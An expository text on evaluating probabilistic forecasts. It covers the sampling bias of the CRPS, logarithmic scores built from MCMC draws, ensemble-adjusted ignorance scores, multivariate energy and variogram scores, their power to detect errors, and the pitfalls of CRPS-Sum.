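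Forecasts with few samples still score worse after this conversion. For a calibrated forecast with m samples, the sampling error in the p-quantile raises the expected value of twice the pinball loss by about p(1 − p)/(mf), where f is the forecast density at that quantile. Averaged over the nine levels of a normal distribution, this raises the score by a fraction of about 0.94/m, nearly the same as the bias in the standard CRPS. A model with 20 samples therefore scores roughly 5% worse than a model that outputs the same distribution's exact quantiles, and one with 100 samples scores roughly 1% worse.

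The 5% is as large as the accuracy gain Amazon reported when Chronos-Bolt replaced samples with quantiles, so sampling error may account for part of that gain. The simplest remedy is to draw more samples for the evaluation. Spreading the draws evenly also helps, as PathFM's results with 32 paths showed.

Neither benchmark's score depends on the forecast's tails beyond the 10% and 90% quantiles. The three tails described earlier have 99% quantiles ranging from 136 to about 182 units, but the shop forecast for day 1 would get the same score with any of them, even if demand reached 180.

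## Can samples be scored with the logarithmic score?

The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave the outcome, so lower is better. If one forecast scores 0.69 lower than another, it gave the outcome twice the density, because the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69. For the normal temperature forecast with mean 18 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, the score is 1.61 if the temperature turns out to be 18 °C, 2.11 if it is 20 °C and 6.11 if it is 24 °C.

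Unlike a parametric forecast, a list of m samples has no formula for the density. The list puts a probability of 1/m on each sampled value and none on the values in between, and a continuous outcome practically never equals a sample exactly. The analyst therefore has to turn the samples into a smooth distribution before computing the logarithmic score, and the score depends partly on how they do it.

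### Events that appear in none of the samples

A yes-or-no event has a probability instead of a density, but small samples still cause problems. Suppose a flood occurs in none of 100 simulated weeks. The raw estimate of its probability is zero, so if a flood then happens, the score is −log 0, which is infinite. The true probability could still be about 3%, since an event with a 3% probability has a 4.8% chance of not appearing in 100 independent samples.

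One infinite score makes the average over all forecasts infinite. If a perfect model makes 500 forecasts of 1% events with 100 samples each, there is an 84% chance that at least one event happens after appearing in none of its 100 samples. The CRPS doesn't have this problem because the Brier score can't exceed 1 for any event.

The usual remedy is to add imaginary samples to the count, a with the event and b without it. If k of the m real samples contain the event, the analyst estimates its probability as (k + a)/(m + a + b).

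| Correction | a and b | Probability after 0 of 100 | Score if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half a sample each way | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50% | 5.3 |
| One sample each way | 1 and 1 | 0.98% | 4.6 |
| 100 samples at a past rate of 0.1% | 0.1 and 99.9 | 0.05% | 7.6 |

Adding one sample each way amounts to assuming, before the simulation, that every probability from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, which is a strange assumption about floods. Adding half a sample each way gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 100%, and the last correction assumes that the past rate still applies. The simulation is the same in every row, so the scores differ only because of these assumptions. To compare models fairly, the analyst should choose one correction before seeing the outcomes and use it for every model.

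This remedy works poorly for continuous quantities. If the analyst divides the temperature range into 1,000 narrow bins and adds one imaginary sample to each, the 1,000 imaginary samples outweigh the 100 real ones.

### Four ways to build a distribution

Many Bayesian models produce forecasts by *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which draws a long sequence of parameter values θ₁, …, θ_m, each obtained by modifying the one before. In the long run, the draws follow the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is given the data. For each θᵢ, the model typically has a closed-form distribution for the outcome, with CDF F(x; θᵢ), and the program can draw one outcome Xᵢ from it.

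*Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2019) compares four ways to turn MCMC draws into a predictive distribution.

| Method | Formula | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical CDF | F̂(x) = share of the Xᵢ at or below x | No | Yes |
| Kernel smoothing | f̂(x) = (1/(mh)) Σ K((x − Xᵢ)/h) | Yes | Yes |
| Fitted normal | F̂(x) = Φ((x − μ̂)/σ̂) | Yes | Yes |
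| Mixture of parameters | F̂(x) = (1/m) Σ F(x; θᵢ) | Yes | Yes |

The *empirical CDF* is the staircase that the standard CRPS estimate uses. It has no density, so it can't have a logarithmic score.

In kernel smoothing, or kernel density estimation, K is the shape of the bump over each sample and h is its width. A common rule for normal bumps is h = 1.06σ̂m^(−1/5), where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the samples and m is the number of samples. Jordan and colleagues warn that the logarithmic score can be very sensitive to h when the outcome falls in the tails. Suppose 100 temperature samples have a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the outcome is 3 °C above the highest of them. The rule gives h = 0.84 °C and a score of about 11.7. Halving h raises the score to about 29.9.

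The *mixture of parameters* averages the closed-form distributions for all the parameter draws, without using the sampled outcomes. Suppose three draws give normal distributions for the temperature with means of 17, 18 and 19 °C and standard deviations of 2, 1.5 and 3 °C. If the observed temperature is 20 °C, their densities there are 0.065, 0.109 and 0.126. The average is 0.100, so the logarithmic score is 2.30. Drawing one temperature from each distribution and smoothing the results would add random error for no benefit.

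The mixture takes longer to score with the CRPS than with the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score needs m density evaluations, while the exact CRPS formula compares all m² pairs of distributions. Krüger and colleagues suggest numerical integration as a faster alternative to the exact formula.

### When do the approximations converge?

Krüger and colleagues call a method *consistent* for a given score if its expected score approaches that of the model's exact predictive distribution as m grows. They calculate the expected score as if outcomes came from the model, so a method can be consistent even if the model forecasts badly.

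If F₀ is the exact CDF and f₀ its density, the gap in expected CRPS is ∫(F̂ − F₀)² dx. For the logarithmic score, the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∫ f₀ log(f₀/f̂) dx, which can be very large or infinite if f̂ is close to zero where f₀ is not.

Because of this difference, the two scores need very different conditions. For the CRPS, the empirical CDF and the mixture of parameters are consistent whenever the exact distribution has a finite mean and the sampler's draws follow the right distribution in the long run. The draws don't have to be independent.

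For the logarithmic score, the proof for the mixture also requires that all outcomes lie in a bounded interval and that the density is continuous and positive throughout it. This excludes normal forecasts. Krüger and colleagues believe that the mixture is consistent under weaker conditions but could not prove it. Kernel smoothing needs further conditions on the bumps, their width and the dependence between draws, and these conditions are hard to check in practice. The fitted normal is consistent for either score only if the exact distribution is normal.

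Kernel smoothing can fail when the distribution has heavy tails. For example, a Student t distribution with 2 degrees of freedom has a finite mean but an infinite variance. If its samples are smoothed with normal kernels, the negative logarithm of the resulting density grows with the square of the distance far from the samples, so the expected logarithmic score is infinite for any number of samples m. The empirical CDF of the same samples still converges when scored with the CRPS.

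### Simulated data and US GDP

Krüger and colleagues measured the errors by simulating a sampler whose exact predictive distribution they knew, a Student t with 14 degrees of freedom. Each parameter draw was the standard deviation of a normal distribution with mean zero, and successive draws were dependent. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

The mixture of parameters was by far the most accurate on both scores. Its median error on the logarithmic score was smaller with 50 parameter draws than kernel smoothing's was with 20,000 draws, and on the CRPS it needed 150 draws to beat kernel smoothing with 20,000. Kernel smoothing's logarithmic score varied widely between repetitions even when m was large, but on the CRPS it did about as well as the empirical CDF. The fitted normal's error stopped shrinking as m grew, because a normal distribution can't exactly match a Student t.

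The simulation suited the mixture unusually well. Every parameter draw gave a normal distribution with the correct mean, and a Student t with 14 degrees of freedom is close to normal, so a few draws were enough. The mixture's advantage should be smaller if each draw gives a narrow distribution centered in a different place.

Krüger and colleagues also forecast quarterly growth in US GDP, using a model in which the mean and the standard deviation both varied between draws. In the model, growth depended on the previous quarter's growth, and the size of the random errors switched between two levels. The 74 forecasts ran from 1996 to 2014 and used only the data available at the time. For each forecast, they ran 16 separate samplers and kept 40,000 draws per sampler.

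The exact distribution was unknown here, so the average scores were compared across the 16 samplers. The mixture's scores varied least at every sample size and tended to be the best. Kernel smoothing did poorly with small samples, and on the CRPS it did worse than the empirical CDF.

The mixture requires a closed-form distribution for each draw. A physical weather simulator doesn't provide one, and even a simple statistical model may not have one for a quantity such as the highest temperature of the week. In these cases, Krüger and colleagues recommend the empirical CDF, which rules out the logarithmic score.

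### Fitting a normal distribution

Fitting a normal distribution to the samples is the simplest way to get a density, but the resulting score ignores everything except the samples' mean and variance. The *Dawid–Sebastiani score* of a forecast with mean μ and variance σ² is

log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ².

The logarithmic score of a normal distribution is half its Dawid–Sebastiani score plus the constant ½ log 2π. Scoring a normal fitted to the samples' mean and variance therefore ranks models exactly as the Dawid–Sebastiani score of the samples would. The Dawid–Sebastiani score is proper, but it is the same for any two distributions with the same mean and variance.

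In the earlier rainfall example, the true distribution was exponential with a mean of 2 mm. An exact exponential forecast has an expected logarithmic score of 1.69, and a normal forecast with the same mean and standard deviation has one of 2.11. If a forecaster supplies a very large sample from the exponential distribution and the analyst fits a normal to it, the expected score of this perfect forecast is also 2.11. Krüger and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem as long as researchers know they are scoring only the mean and variance.

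### Correcting the fitted normal for ensemble size

Even when the normal is the right family, small ensembles score worse because the fitted mean and variance contain sampling error. Siegert, Ferro and colleagues (2019), in *The ensemble-adjusted Ignorance Score for forecasts issued as normal distributions*, derived a fair version of the logarithmic score, which meteorologists also call the ignorance score. For m independent, normally distributed members with mean μ̂ and variance σ̂² (dividing by m − 1), it is

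½ log(2πσ̂²) + ½ × (m − 3)/(m − 1) × (y − μ̂)²/σ̂² − ½[ψ((m − 1)/2) − log((m − 1)/2) + 1/m],

where ψ is the digamma function, available in most statistical software. Its average equals the score of an infinitely large ensemble. For ten members with a mean of 18 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the correction lowers the score from 2.11 to 2.01 if the outcome is 20 °C, and from 6.11 to 5.12 if it is 24 °C.

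The uncorrected score also rewards the wrong spread. A small ensemble sometimes underestimates the variance badly, and the logarithmic score penalises this so heavily that drawing members from a wider distribution improves the average score. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014) point out in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* that the uncorrected CRPS instead favours ensembles that are too narrow. The results in this table follow from the formulas for the logarithmic score.

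| Members | Excess in a calibrated ensemble's logarithmic score | Spread with the best logarithmic score, relative to the correct spread |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.73 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

With fewer than four members, the expected score is infinite. For large ensembles of m members, the excess is close to 1/m. This is a special case of a result for several variables that Leutbecher and Baran (2024) derived in *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score*.

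Siegert and colleagues tested the correction on forecasts of European summer temperatures for 1981 to 2010. They split a 51-member ensemble into groups of 10 and 41, which scored 0.91 and 0.76 (lower is better). The smaller group looked worse than a forecast made from 30 years of past observations, which scored 0.87. Adjusting the smaller group's score to 41 members gave 0.74, close to the larger group's score. With only 30 summers, however, the standard errors were 0.11 to 0.22.

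A second test used about a million pairs of forecasts and observations from a 200-member weather ensemble. For forecasts five days ahead, the uncorrected scores of 4-member and 200-member ensembles differed by 1.75 for temperature and 1.25 for wind. The correction reduced such differences to less than 0.1, even though 64% of the temperature ensembles and 38% of the wind ensembles failed a test for normality. The remaining differences were larger for ensembles that were further from normal.

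### Should only the density at the outcome matter?

A score is *local* if it depends only on the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) shows that, apart from rescaling, the logarithmic score is the only differentiable proper score that is local. Suppose a forecast with density f receives the score s(f(y)), and the forecaster believes the density is q. Then f = q must minimize the expected score ∫ s(f(y))q(y) dy among all densities that integrate to one. This requires s′(q)q to be constant, so s must be a multiple of the logarithm plus a constant.

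The argument for locality is that a forecaster's score shouldn't depend on the probability they gave to things that didn't happen. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, shows that the CRPS can give the better score to a forecast that practically ruled out the outcome. Here is a similar example. Two forecasts each have two equally likely peaks with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 18 °C.

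| Forecast | Density at 18 °C | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with peaks at 14 and 22 °C | 0.00000000000001 | 32.2 | 1.86 °C |
| B, with peaks at 18 and 26 °C | 0.40 | 0.92 | 2.06 °C |

A gets the better CRPS because 18 °C is its median. This ranking is less absurd if users care about thresholds. For almost every threshold from 14 to 22 °C, A gives a 50% chance of exceeding it, and B does the same from 18 to 26 °C. Both forecasts' probabilities are therefore off by 50 percentage points over a range of about 8 °C, so their CRPS values are similar.

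Du gives two further arguments for the logarithmic score. First, with base-2 logarithms, a difference of one means that one forecast gave the outcome twice the density that the other did, whereas differences in CRPS have no such simple meaning. Second, differences in the logarithmic score stay the same when the variable is changed. In one of Du's examples, the CRPS ranked the same two forecasts differently for the same outcome when it was calculated for wind power, which depends on the cube of wind speed, instead of wind speed itself.

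Supporters of the CRPS want a score to reward forecasts for putting probability near the outcome. The logarithmic score doesn't do this, because it depends only on the density at the outcome itself. Extreme outcomes also affect the CRPS less than the logarithmic score. With the normal temperature forecast, an outcome of 30 °C instead of 24 °C raises the logarithmic score from 6.1 to 19.6 and the CRPS from 4.9 to 10.9 °C. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (2025), a paper on economic forecasting, reports both scores and mentions these advantages of the CRPS.

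According to *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025), the CRPS also remains proper under simple weights that emphasize certain outcomes, such as extremes, while the logarithmic score does not.

The logarithmic score and the CRPS can also rank ordinary forecasts differently. Suppose the true standard deviation is 2 °C and two normal forecasts both have the correct mean. The forecast with a standard deviation of 3 °C has a better (lower) expected logarithmic score than the one with 1.33 °C, 2.24 against 2.33, but a slightly worse expected CRPS, 1.18 °C against 1.17 °C.

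Krüger and colleagues consider the choice between the two properties subjective, while Du recommends always including the logarithmic score. This is reasonable for forecasts with a known density. When only samples are available, the CRPS is the safer choice, because the logarithmic score for an outcome in the tails may depend more on the smoothing method than on the forecast.

### Models with both a density and a sampler

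Some models provide a density for the score and samples for everything else. A joint normal forecast provides both from the same mean and covariance matrix. *Normalizing flows* are neural networks that turn random noise into a forecast through an invertible function. To compute the density of an outcome, the program runs the function backwards to find the matching noise, then adjusts the noise's density for how much the function stretches or compresses values at that point.

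Waghmare and Ziegel note that this calculation can require a lot of computation and is difficult if the function has no convenient inverse. For other models, the density formula is known except for a constant factor. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) describes proper scores for these models that also use derivatives of the density at the outcome, so the unknown factor cancels out. A sample alone doesn't provide these derivatives either.

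Autoregressive networks such as DeepAR can score an observed path without drawing any samples. The analyst feeds in the actual values up to each step, takes the logarithmic score of the next value, and adds up the results:

−log f(y₁, …, y_H) = −Σ log f(y_h; y₁, …, y_{h−1}).

This is the exact logarithmic score of the whole path.

Scoring the forecast for hour 24 alone does require samples, because the network's distribution for that hour depends on the 23 hours before it. The analyst can draw 100 paths up to hour 23 and average the 100 closed-form distributions for hour 24, as in the mixture of parameters. This avoids choosing a bump width but may still need many paths. In a random walk with step size σ, each of the 100 distributions has a standard deviation of σ, while the full forecast for hour 24 has a standard deviation of 4.9σ. The average is therefore uneven, and its tails depend on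 the few most extreme paths.

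## How are joint forecasts over many steps and variables scored?

Many benchmarks score a forecast of several time steps by averaging the CRPS over the steps. The CRPS at each step depends only on that step's marginal distribution, so two forecasts with the same marginals get the same average score even if their dependence between steps differs.

Suppose two forecasts each consist of three sample paths of a shop's sales over two days, and the shop then sells one unit each day.

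| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Paths (day 1, day 2) | (1, 1), (2, 2), (4, 4) | (1, 4), (2, 2), (4, 1) |
| Average CRPS per day | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Energy score | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| Variogram score | 0 | 4 |

Forecasts A and B both have the values 1, 2 and 4 on each day, so their CRPS is the same. But in A a busy day follows a busy day, while in B it follows a quiet one.

### The energy score and the variogram score

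The *energy score* has the same form as the CRPS, but uses the straight-line distance between two paths instead of the distance between two numbers:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖,

where X and X′ are independent paths from the forecast F, and y is the observed path. The symbol ‖·‖ stands for the square root of the sum of squared differences over all steps and components. For a single quantity, the energy score equals the CRPS.

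For forecast B, the distances from the three paths to the outcome (1, 1) are 3, 1.41 and 3, which average 2.47. The distances between the paths are 2.24, 4.24 and 2.24. Their sum divided by m² = 9 is 0.97, so the standard estimate of the energy score is 2.47 − 0.97 = 1.50.

The energy score is strictly proper, so only the true joint distribution has the best expected score. However, the score depends on the units of each variable. If a forecast gives temperature in degrees Celsius and pressure in pascals, pressure errors of a few hundred pascals will outweigh temperature errors of 2 °C, so analysts have to rescale the variables first.

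The *variogram score* compares the differences between pairs of quantities:

VS(F, y) = Σ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)².

The sum runs over all pairs i and j. The weights wᵢⱼ let the analyst emphasize some pairs, and p is usually 0.5 or 1. The table uses p = 1 and a weight of 1. The shop's actual sales on the two days differ by 0, and those in B's paths differ by 3, 0 and 3, an average of 2. The score is therefore (0 − 2)² = 4.

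A single outcome is weak evidence of which forecast is better. If the shop had sold one unit and then four, B would have scored better on both measures, with an energy score of 1.19 against 1.80 and a variogram score of 1 against 9.

The variogram score doesn't change when an error shifts all quantities by the same amount. Adding 10 units to every value in A leaves its variogram score at 0 but raises its energy score from 0.94 to 15.1. The variogram score also uses only the size of each difference, so forecasting a rise of 3 °C gets the same score as forecasting a fall of 3 °C. The score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and analysts need to combine it with a score for the marginals.

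### How weakly does the energy score react to wrong correlations?

The average *squared* distance between two independent draws is twice the sum of the components' variances, whatever their correlations. Correlation changes only how much the distances vary, which has a small effect on their average. For two standard normal variables, the average distance between two draws is 1.77 if the variables are independent and 1.60 if they are always equal.

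Pinson and Tastu concluded in 2013, from simulations with two normally distributed quantities, that the energy score distinguishes poorly between different dependence structures. Ziel and Berk repeated and extended that study in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) and reached a different conclusion. They varied the true correlation and the forecast correlation from −1 to 1, with 512 forecasts of 16,384 samples each in every case.

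When the true correlation was −0.8 and the forecast correlation was 0.3, the energy score was only 5% worse than for a perfect forecast. The variogram score was about 25% worse, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the means and covariances, was about 175% worse.

But these percentages don't measure how well a score detects errors. In this study, a perfect forecast has an expected Dawid–Sebastiani score of zero when the correlation is 0.93, so even a tiny error would be an infinite percentage change. A score detects errors well if the difference between two forecasts' scores is large compared with its random variation. The Diebold–Mariano test measures this by dividing the average difference by its standard error, and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance.

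By this test, the energy score did almost as well as the Dawid–Sebastiani score. With a true correlation of zero, these forecast correlations produced a test statistic of about 4 or more:

| Score | Negative forecast correlation | Positive forecast correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Sebastiani | −0.4 or below | 0.4 or above |
| Energy | −0.5 or below | 0.4 or above |
| Variogram | −0.5 or below | 0.6 or above |

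Ziel and Berk also proposed a score that multiplies the CRPS of the marginals by an energy score for the copula. In the example with correlations of −0.8 and 0.3, this score changed by 12%, more than twice as much as the ordinary energy score. But its test statistics were lower, so it was worse at detecting the error.

In a second experiment, Ziel and Berk adapted a study by Scheuerer and Hamill, who introduced the variogram score in 2015. Scheuerer and Hamill had reported that the energy score reacts strongly to errors in the mean, less to errors in the variance and least to errors in the correlation, but they had chosen the sizes of the errors ad hoc. Ziel and Berk instead chose six errors that each worsened the expected logarithmic score by the same amount. The true correlation was 0.71, and each of 64 repetitions used 256 forecasts with 8,192 samples.

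The energy score detected all six errors, but with less certainty than the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is designed for normal distributions. The average test statistics were about 3 to 8 for the energy score and 5 to 9 for the Dawid–Sebastiani score. The variogram score missed a shift common to both quantities, but its statistics for the errors it could detect were 3 to 9.

These results are for only two quantities and thousands of samples, but real forecasts usually have far more quantities and fewer samples. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) makes a similar criticism, that earlier comparisons used very simple simulations, and tests the scores on financial data instead.

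### The joint logarithmic score

If a model provides a joint density f, the analyst can score the whole observed path y with the *joint logarithmic score*, −log f(y). This score is very sensitive to dependence. In the earlier shop example, demand on each of two days is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The table compares two forecasts with these marginals.

| Demand on the two days | Score if the forecast assumes independence | Score if it assumes a correlation of 0.8 |
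|---|---|---|
| 116.4 and 116.4 | 9.13 | 7.43 |
| 116.4 and 83.6 | 9.13 | 19.38 |

The forecast with a correlation of 0.8 gave the first outcome 5.5 times the density that the independent forecast did. But it gave almost no density to the second outcome, a busy day followed by a quiet one, so its score there was very poor.

If a model provides only samples, smoothing them to estimate a density works even worse for many quantities than for one. The Dawid–Sebastiani score doesn't need a density, but computing it requires inverting the samples' covariance matrix, which is possible only with more samples than quantities. A forecast of 72 weather quantities therefore needs at least 73 samples, and far more for an accurate result.

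### How many forecasts does it take to detect an error?

*Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) tests the scores on forecasts of 16 to 4,096 quantities. It introduces 19 types of error and measures each score's *power*, the chance that a test based on 30 forecasts detects the error. A perfect forecast has a 5% chance of failing the test. The paper sets the size of each error so that the joint logarithmic score has a power of 80%.

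The table shows selected results. Each figure is the best power at any number of samples, averaged over the different numbers of quantities. Where the researchers tested two ways of estimating a score, the table gives the better result.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy | Variogram | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mean for every quantity | 84% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| Equal correlations between all quantities missing | 9% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
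| Correlations within separate pairs missing | 8% | 11% | 21% | 38% |
| Skewness missing | 33% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| One peak instead of two | 9% | 10% | 8% | 7% |

The Dawid–Sebastiani score detected missing correlations best, but those tests used normally distributed data, which suits it. None of the scores reliably detected any of the errors in the last four rows.

More forecasts would increase power, because averaging over them reduces random variation in the score. A score with 25% power with 30 forecasts would need about 200 to reach 80%, and one with 10% power would need about 1,400.

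The number of samples also affects how well the scores detect errors. With up to 32 quantities and at least 1,024 samples, the CRPS and the energy score detected errors in the mean as well as the logarithmic score did. With fewer samples than quantities, their power to detect these errors fell below 20%, and they would have needed about 300 forecasts to match the logarithmic score.

Common benchmarks are far from meeting these conditions. Marcotte and colleagues found that researchers typically evaluated models on only seven forecasts of 8,880 quantities each for an electricity dataset, and on five forecasts of 60,000 quantities each for a Wikipedia dataset. These evaluations usually used 100 to 1,000 samples. The electricity data cover 5,790 time points, so researchers could have evaluated more forecasts.

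The poor results for large forecasts are partly due to the study's design. Because the logarithmic score can combine weak evidence from many quantities, the researchers had to make the errors smaller as the number of quantities grew. The missing correlation was 0.21 with 16 quantities and 0.0012 with 4,096. Correlations between neighbouring hours or nearby weather stations are often much stronger, so a forecast that leaves them out is easier to detect.

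A more realistic test supports this. The researchers fitted a joint model to solar power data, treated it as the truth and introduced three errors. They used 30 forecasts of 9,864 quantities, with 100 samples each. They also calculated how much profit each error would cost an operator who must decide a day ahead which plants to run and how much electricity to sell.

| Error in the forecast | Lost profit | Power of CRPS | Power of energy score | Power of variogram score |
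|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correlations removed | 2.3% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 100% | 19% | 5% |

The energy and variogram scores always detected the missing correlations, even with about 100 times as many quantities as samples. But they usually missed the most expensive error, which the CRPS always detected. This is a good reason to report the CRPS alongside a joint score.

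### The cost of comparing every pair of paths

Sorting the samples makes the CRPS faster to compute, but paths have no natural order, so the usual estimate of the energy score compares all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of the m paths. With 1,000 paths of 72 quantities, this takes about 36 million subtractions. The variogram score compares pairs of quantities within each path, so its computing time grows with the square of the number of quantities but only in proportion to m.

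| Forecast | Subtractions for the energy score | Subtractions for the variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| 72 quantities, 1,000 paths | 36 million | 2.6 million |
| 2,016 quantities, 100 paths | 10 million | 203 million |

A faster estimate of the energy score pairs each path in the first half of the ensemble with one in the second half, so it needs only m/2 distances between paths. In Marcotte and colleagues' tests, this slightly reduced the power to detect errors, from 83% to 76% for wrong means and from 25% to 21% for missing equal correlations. Ziel and Berk suggest a compromise that compares each path with the next K in the list.

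### Small ensembles

The standard estimate of the energy score has the same bias as that of the CRPS. If the forecast is calibrated and the m paths are independent, the expected score is too high by a fraction 1/m.

This bias explains most of the gains from larger ensembles in *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (Landry, Monteleoni and Charantonis, 2025). The paper's model corrects forecasts of temperature and wind gusts at 122 stations in western Europe. The researchers varied the number of paths the model generated and compared the energy score with that of a 51-member ensemble. The last column shows the change that the 1/m bias alone would produce.

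| Members | Measured change in the energy score | Change expected from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% worse | 47.1% worse |
| 4 | 27.8% worse | 22.6% worse |
| 16 | 4.3% worse | 4.2% worse |
| 32 | 1.2% worse | 1.1% worse |
| 64 | 0.4% better | 0.4% better |
| 128 | 1.2% better | 1.2% better |
| 256 | 1.6% better | 1.5% better |

The two columns are almost identical for ensembles of 16 or more members. Larger ensembles represented the model's distribution more precisely but did not improve the distribution itself. The smallest ensembles did worse than expected from the bias.

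Landry and colleagues warned that these gains need careful interpretation. The correction that makes the CRPS fair also works for the energy score, which scores several quantities together, because its derivation doesn't require the distances to be between single numbers. Landry and colleagues said they knew of no equivalent of the fair CRPS for several quantities, but Delefosse and colleagues use the fair energy score to compare weather models.

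### Scoring a total, a maximum or a regional average

If users care about a particular quantity, such as the week's total demand, the analyst can score it directly by calculating the total for each of the m paths and computing the CRPS of these totals against the observed total. This needs only sorting, and the fair correction applies as usual. In the three-path example, A's totals are 2, 4 and 8 and B's are 5, 4 and 5. The shop sold two units in total, so the CRPS is 1.33 for A and 2.44 for B.

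The score of a well-chosen summary can be very sensitive to dependence. In the earlier example of 24 hourly temperatures, drawing each hour independently gives the daily average a standard deviation of 0.41 °C instead of 1.42 °C. This makes the expected CRPS of the daily average 18% worse, while the CRPS for each hour stays the same. In Choi and colleagues' tests, adding dependence over time improved the CRPS for the forecast's maximum far more than it improved the energy score.

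Weather forecasters call the CRPS of a regional average or maximum a *pooled CRPS*. GenCast's developers calculated it for regions of many sizes. Scores for small regions test whether the model captures how neighbouring places vary together, and scores for large regions test whether it gets the extent of a weather system right.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend the integrated Brier score for forecasts of when a series first crosses a threshold. At each step, the analyst takes the share of forecast paths that haven't yet crossed, subtracts 1 if the real series hasn't crossed either and 0 if it has, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares over all steps. It equals the CRPS of the crossing time divided by the number of steps, if paths that never cross count as crossing one step after the end.

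### Why a good score for the sum can mislead

*CRPS-Sum*, a score that Salinas and colleagues introduced in 2019 and many machine-learning papers adopted, adds up all components at each time step and calculates the CRPS of the sum. Like any score based on a summary, it can't reveal errors that leave the summary unchanged, so a forecast can get individual components wrong without affecting its score if the distribution of the sum stays the same.

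*Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* tests CRPS-Sum on the exchange rates of eight currencies by comparing GP-Copula, a leading model at the time, with two trivial forecasts. One takes the average of the eight latest rates, adds a little random noise and uses the result for every currency. The other adds noise to each currency's own latest rate.

| Forecast (lower scores are better) | CRPS-Sum | CRPS | Energy score |
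|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Copula | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0043 |
| Same average for all eight | 0.0049 | 0.4425 | 0.2037 |
| Latest rate for each | 0.0048 | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |

The first trivial forecast is useless for any single currency, with a CRPS 48 times that of GP-Copula. Its CRPS-Sum is still better than GP-Copula's, because eight times the average equals the sum. The second trivial forecast beat GP-Copula on all three scores, so that result isn't due to a flaw in CRPS-Sum. Daily exchange rates behave much like random walks, so the latest rate is hard to improve on.

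CRPS-Sum is also more sensitive to some correlation errors than to others. Suppose a forecast treats two standard normal quantities as independent, so their sum has a standard deviation of 1.41. The correct value is 0.45 if their true correlation is −0.9, which makes the forecast of the sum more than three times too wide, but 1.95 if the correlation is 0.9, which makes it only 27% too narrow. With a correlation of −1, the quantities cancel out and the sum contains no information about either of them.

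CRPS-Sum is a reasonable score for someone who needs the total, such as a grid operator adding up the output of many solar plants. Anyone using it as a general measure of a joint forecast should at least also report the CRPS of each component.

### Which joint scores do recent evaluations use?

General time-series benchmarks still mostly score each step separately. GIFT-Eval and fev-bench score quantiles at individual steps, so capturing the dependence between steps correctly doesn't improve a model's place in their main rankings. Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend the energy or variogram score for bands around whole paths and for scenarios, and the CRPS or pinball loss for intervals at single steps.

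Weather researchers use joint scores more often. Delefosse and colleagues (2026) report the fair energy score alongside the fair CRPS, the Brier score for extremes and the ratio of spread to error. They compare their model with GenCast and the European physical ensemble.

Landry and colleagues report the energy score and a local variogram score, which uses only groups of five neighbouring stations. They chose the local version because including distant, weakly correlated stations makes the variogram score less sensitive. The table shows their results for temperature and wind gusts together.

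| Forecast | Energy score | Local variogram score |
|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble with average biases removed | 21.60 | 7.72 |
| Normal distributions from a neural network, joined by ensemble copula coupling | 18.82 | 8.14 |
| Flow-matching model | 18.13 | 6.17 |

The neural network's energy score was 13% better than the physical ensemble's, but its local variogram score was 5% worse. The energy score alone would not have shown this deterioration. The flow-matching model scored best on both, beating the neural network by 4% on the energy score and 24% on the local variogram score.

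## What happens when a model is trained or corrected against a sample-based score?

Developers also use scores to train forecasting models and correct their output. A program adjusts the model's parameters to improve the average score over past cases, so a biased score can bias the forecasts. The risk is greatest when the program estimates the score from only a few samples.

### Fitting a formula

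Raw weather ensembles are often biased and too narrow. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, correct both faults by turning the ensemble into a normal distribution. If the members are interchangeable, the method needs four numbers, a, b, v and w:

mean = a + b × (ensemble mean)

variance = v + w × (ensemble variance).

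For example, if a = 2, b = 1, v = 1 and w = 3, an ensemble with a mean of 16 °C and a variance of 1 becomes a normal distribution with a mean of 18 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C.

The program chooses the numbers that give the lowest average CRPS over past forecasts. The CRPS of a normal distribution has an exact formula, so the program doesn't need to draw samples from the corrected forecast. But the method assumes that each quantity is normally distributed, and it gives a separate distribution for each one.

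### Training on a few members

A neural network that turns random noise into weather maps usually has no such formula. For each past case, the training program generates a few members, scores them against what happened and adjusts the network. Every extra member takes more memory and computing time, so developers often use only two to four.

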